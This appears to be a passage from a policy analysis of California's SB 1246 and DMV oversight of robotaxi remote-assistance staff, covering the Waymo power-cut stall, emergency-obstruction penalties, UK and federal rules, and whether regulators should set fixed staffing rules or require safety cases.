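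The testing rules don't attach a fine to the notice. The DMV can instead demand data and video, and it can shrink a fleet, limit its hours or area, or require a person on board. It can do so immediately if it finds an imminent hazard. These powers let the DMV respond to one problem without shutting down a company's whole operation. For example, the freeway ban that Paoletto reported let Waymo's cars keep running on other streets.

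SB 1246 also lets cities and counties sue. Companies will face penalties of up to $10,000 if a vehicle obstructs emergency responders for more than 30 minutes, according to IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026). Waymo said its car delayed the ambulance in Austin for under three minutes, so a similar case in California would bring no penalty under this provision. The March bill would have allowed a $10,000 penalty for any interference with an emergency.

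One of Senator Cortese's own examples is borderline. In August 2025, a driverless vehicle became stranded near a grass fire outside Redwood City, and a highway patrol officer took about 30 minutes to get into it and move it, according to his office's *Senator Cortese’s SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles*.

According to the same announcement, the power cut stalled about 1,500 Waymo vehicles, and the California Senate Judiciary Committee wrote of "thousands". Waymo reported in its filing that 829 of its vehicles were in the affected area. The blocked fire truck and the 53-minute call were strong enough arguments for the law without the larger numbers.

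Britain's Act makes the licensed operator generally responsible for detecting problems during a journey and responding to them. The duty to detect could matter a good deal, because American companies mostly wait for the vehicle to request help, and a car that drives into a closed lane without detecting a problem won't send a request. A British operator might need another way to notice, depending on how the secondary rules define the duty.

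Congress could still override California's rules. The SELF DRIVE Act, introduced in the House in February 2026, would set national safety standards and strengthen NHTSA, according to CCJ's *California sets rules for driverless trucking*. The California Senate Judiciary Committee noted that the bill expressly displaced state and local laws on autonomous vehicles, but in April it thought the bill's passage was speculative. If the bill passed in that form without its own rules on remote staff, it could displace California's standards without replacing them.

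### Fixed rules or proof of safety?

A government can tell a company how to run its control room or require the company to prove that its own arrangements are safe. The March version of SB 1246 mostly took the first approach. California's DMV and the United Nations regulation on automated driving systems mostly take the second. The UN regulation, which its drafters aimed to finish in 2026, centres on a safety case and an audited safety management system.

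The best argument for fixed rules is that a company has a financial interest in believing its own safety case. Spare agents cost money every day, while the surge that would justify them may come once a year. A regulator with a small staff may struggle to find the weak assumption in a long technical argument, but it can easily count the agents on duty. Waymo had evidence from smaller power cuts that its confirmation rule worked, and could have sincerely defended the rule until it failed.

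Fixed rules also apply equally to every company. When each company decides for itself what is safe, a cautious operator pays for staff that a less cautious competitor doesn't hire.

A precise rule can still address the wrong problem. Requiring agents to work in the United States would not have prevented the mistake in Austin, and a latency limit would not have shortened the queue during the power cut. Requiring a company to prove safety makes it start from its actual hazards and lets it use fewer agents as the cars improve.

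Reason Foundation adds that American policy has opposed prescriptive standards written specially by government since the 1990s, when Congress passed the National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act. That law directs federal agencies to prefer standards developed by industry and other experts. It doesn't bind California, and the value of an industry standard such as AVSC's best practice depends on its content.

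Proving safety also requires a definition of "safe". The DMV asks whether operations pose an "unreasonable risk", but its testing rules don't define the phrase. Officials can therefore use their judgement, but companies have little idea how many late answers would be too many.

California's 30-second rule for emergency calls avoids the main drawbacks of both approaches. It sets a response time and lets the company decide how many people, centres or automatic systems it needs to meet it. The DMV could set a similar limit for answering vehicles, but only for those waiting in a traffic lane or a junction. A company could meet that limit by hiring more staff, withdrawing cars before a storm, or letting a car leave the junction without waiting for an answer.

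Such a limit would have to apply on the worst evening of the year as well as on average. If a fleet handled a million requests a year and answered 99.9% of them in time, the 1,000 late answers could all fall during one power cut. A time limit alone would reward agents for answering before looking properly, so the regulator would also need to check a sample of answers for accuracy.

Qualifications are probably better suited to a fixed minimum, because a regulator can't easily measure staff's judgement from outside the company. A practical test would be a better minimum than a degree or a particular state's licence. California's rules already require assessments for each type of request, but they let the company write and mark the test.
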